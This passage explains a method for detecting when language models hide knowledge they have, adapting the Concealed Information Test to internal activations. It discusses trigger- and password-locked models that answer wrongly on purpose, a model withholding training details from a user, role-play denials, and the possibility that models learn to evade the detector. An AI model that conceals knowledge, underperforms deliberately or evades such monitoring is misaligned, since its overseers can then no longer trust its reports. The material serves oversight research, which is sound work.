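A model that gives a wrong answer or professes doubt may be hiding the right answer, or it may lack it. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to tell these cases apart by adapting the *Concealed Information Test* from criminal investigation. In this test, the examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones, such as the real murder weapon among other weapons. A suspect who recognizes the true detail tends to react to it more strongly, even while denying any knowledge of it.

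Dingeto's version measures a model's internal activity instead of a bodily reaction:

1. Give the model multiple-choice questions that it answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
2. Record its internal activity at the end of each option, and calculate the average difference between right and wrong options.
3. Give it a new question, and find the option whose activity lies furthest in the direction of that difference. This is the option that the model "recognizes".

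When Dingeto told eight models to answer wrongly, the method still identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models could not answer, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, not far above the 0.25 expected by chance with four options. The signal also seems to influence what a model does. Adding it to a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random changes of the same size.

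The method also distinguishes hidden knowledge from knowledge that developers have tried to erase. These are results for three altered versions of Gemma 2 9B:

| Version of the model | Recognition of the right answer | Recognition on questions it never knew |
|---|---|---|
| Answers wrongly unless a trigger appears | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Answers wrongly without a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Trained to forget the subject | 0.39 | 0.35 |

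Recognition in the last case was 0.85 before the training to forget. "Erased" here means that no prompt or password brings the answer back, though further training sometimes can.

The method works less well when the supervisor doesn't know in advance which questions the model can answer. Dingeto then scores each reply by how much more strongly the model recognizes some other option than the one it gave. In the model that needed a trigger, a randomly chosen reply that hid a known answer scored higher than a randomly chosen reply given in ignorance 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a detector that used only the model's outward behaviour and 50% for chance. The method needs a list of candidate answers and, for this kind of detection, an unaltered copy of the model. It cannot tell erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, and a model can be trained to evade it.

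If a model recognizes the right answer, it has information about that answer, which counts against ignorance but doesn't show that the model could have reported it. Calderon and colleagues found that models could not recall many of their stored facts when asked directly, and a model might still recognize such a fact among four options. Dingeto avoids this problem by counting an answer as hidden only if the model gives it in honest conditions. A supervisor who has seen a model recognize an answer, but not give it in honest conditions, can't yet tell concealment from poor self-knowledge.

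### Marks of concealment and their innocent explanations

If an assistant's conduct keeps showing more knowledge than its reports, as in the count and sufficiency tests, four further observations favour concealment over poor self-knowledge, which should affect harmless topics too and shouldn't vary with the audience. Each also has innocent explanations:

| Observation | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|
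| The assistant understates its confidence only on certain topics | Confidentiality instructions, or caution that training attached to the topic |
| The understatement depends on who is asking or what an admission would lead to | Some users have permission to know, or the assistant takes the situation for role-play |
| The assistant readily gives fuller reports when honesty is encouraged | The encouragement improved its recall or self-knowledge, or it had misunderstood how much detail to give |
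| Its answers are right less often than guessing would be | Mislabelled options, a preference for certain positions, or a misconception |

Confidentiality can be hard to distinguish from concealment for the assistant's own ends. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks a specially trained model whether it has learned to output any special tokens. The model reasons that details of its training may be confidential and that it should neither confirm nor deny them, and it gives a general answer. This hides a fact from the user, but an assistant protecting a company's passwords might reason the same way. The supervisor can test whether confidentiality is the reason by explicitly permitting the assistant to disclose what it knows. If the assistant still understates what it knows, confidentiality becomes a less likely explanation.

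Role-play can make a model's honesty seem to depend on its audience. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret agent whose facility has had a security breach. When the President asks about it, the model insists that everything is secure, but it writes the scene like a novel, describing its posture and steady voice. It may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead the real user. A supervisor should therefore use realistic tasks and vary only the consequences of an admission.

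Wrong answers can be deliberate without being deceptive. Smith and colleagues also gave Gemma 3 27B questions about dangerous biology from a user who claimed to be making a weapon and demanded a one-letter answer. The model often gave a wrong letter and immediately explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. An automatic test that recorded only the letter would have missed the explanation. Honest misconceptions can also push a score below chance if the questions have tempting wrong answers. To rule this out, the supervisor can ask the same questions when the assistant has no reason to hide anything. A misconception should produce the same wrong answers there.

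Several marks are stronger evidence of concealment than one only if they don't share an innocent cause. Suppose every concealer shows the first three marks in the table, and a third of honest assistants show each one. If the marks are independent among honest assistants, only one in 27 shows all three, and finding them raises the probability of concealment from 5% to 59%. But a single confidentiality instruction could make an honest assistant guarded on one topic, open with authorized users and forthcoming once it has permission. If the same third of honest assistants shows all three marks for this reason, finding them raises the probability from 5% to only 14%.
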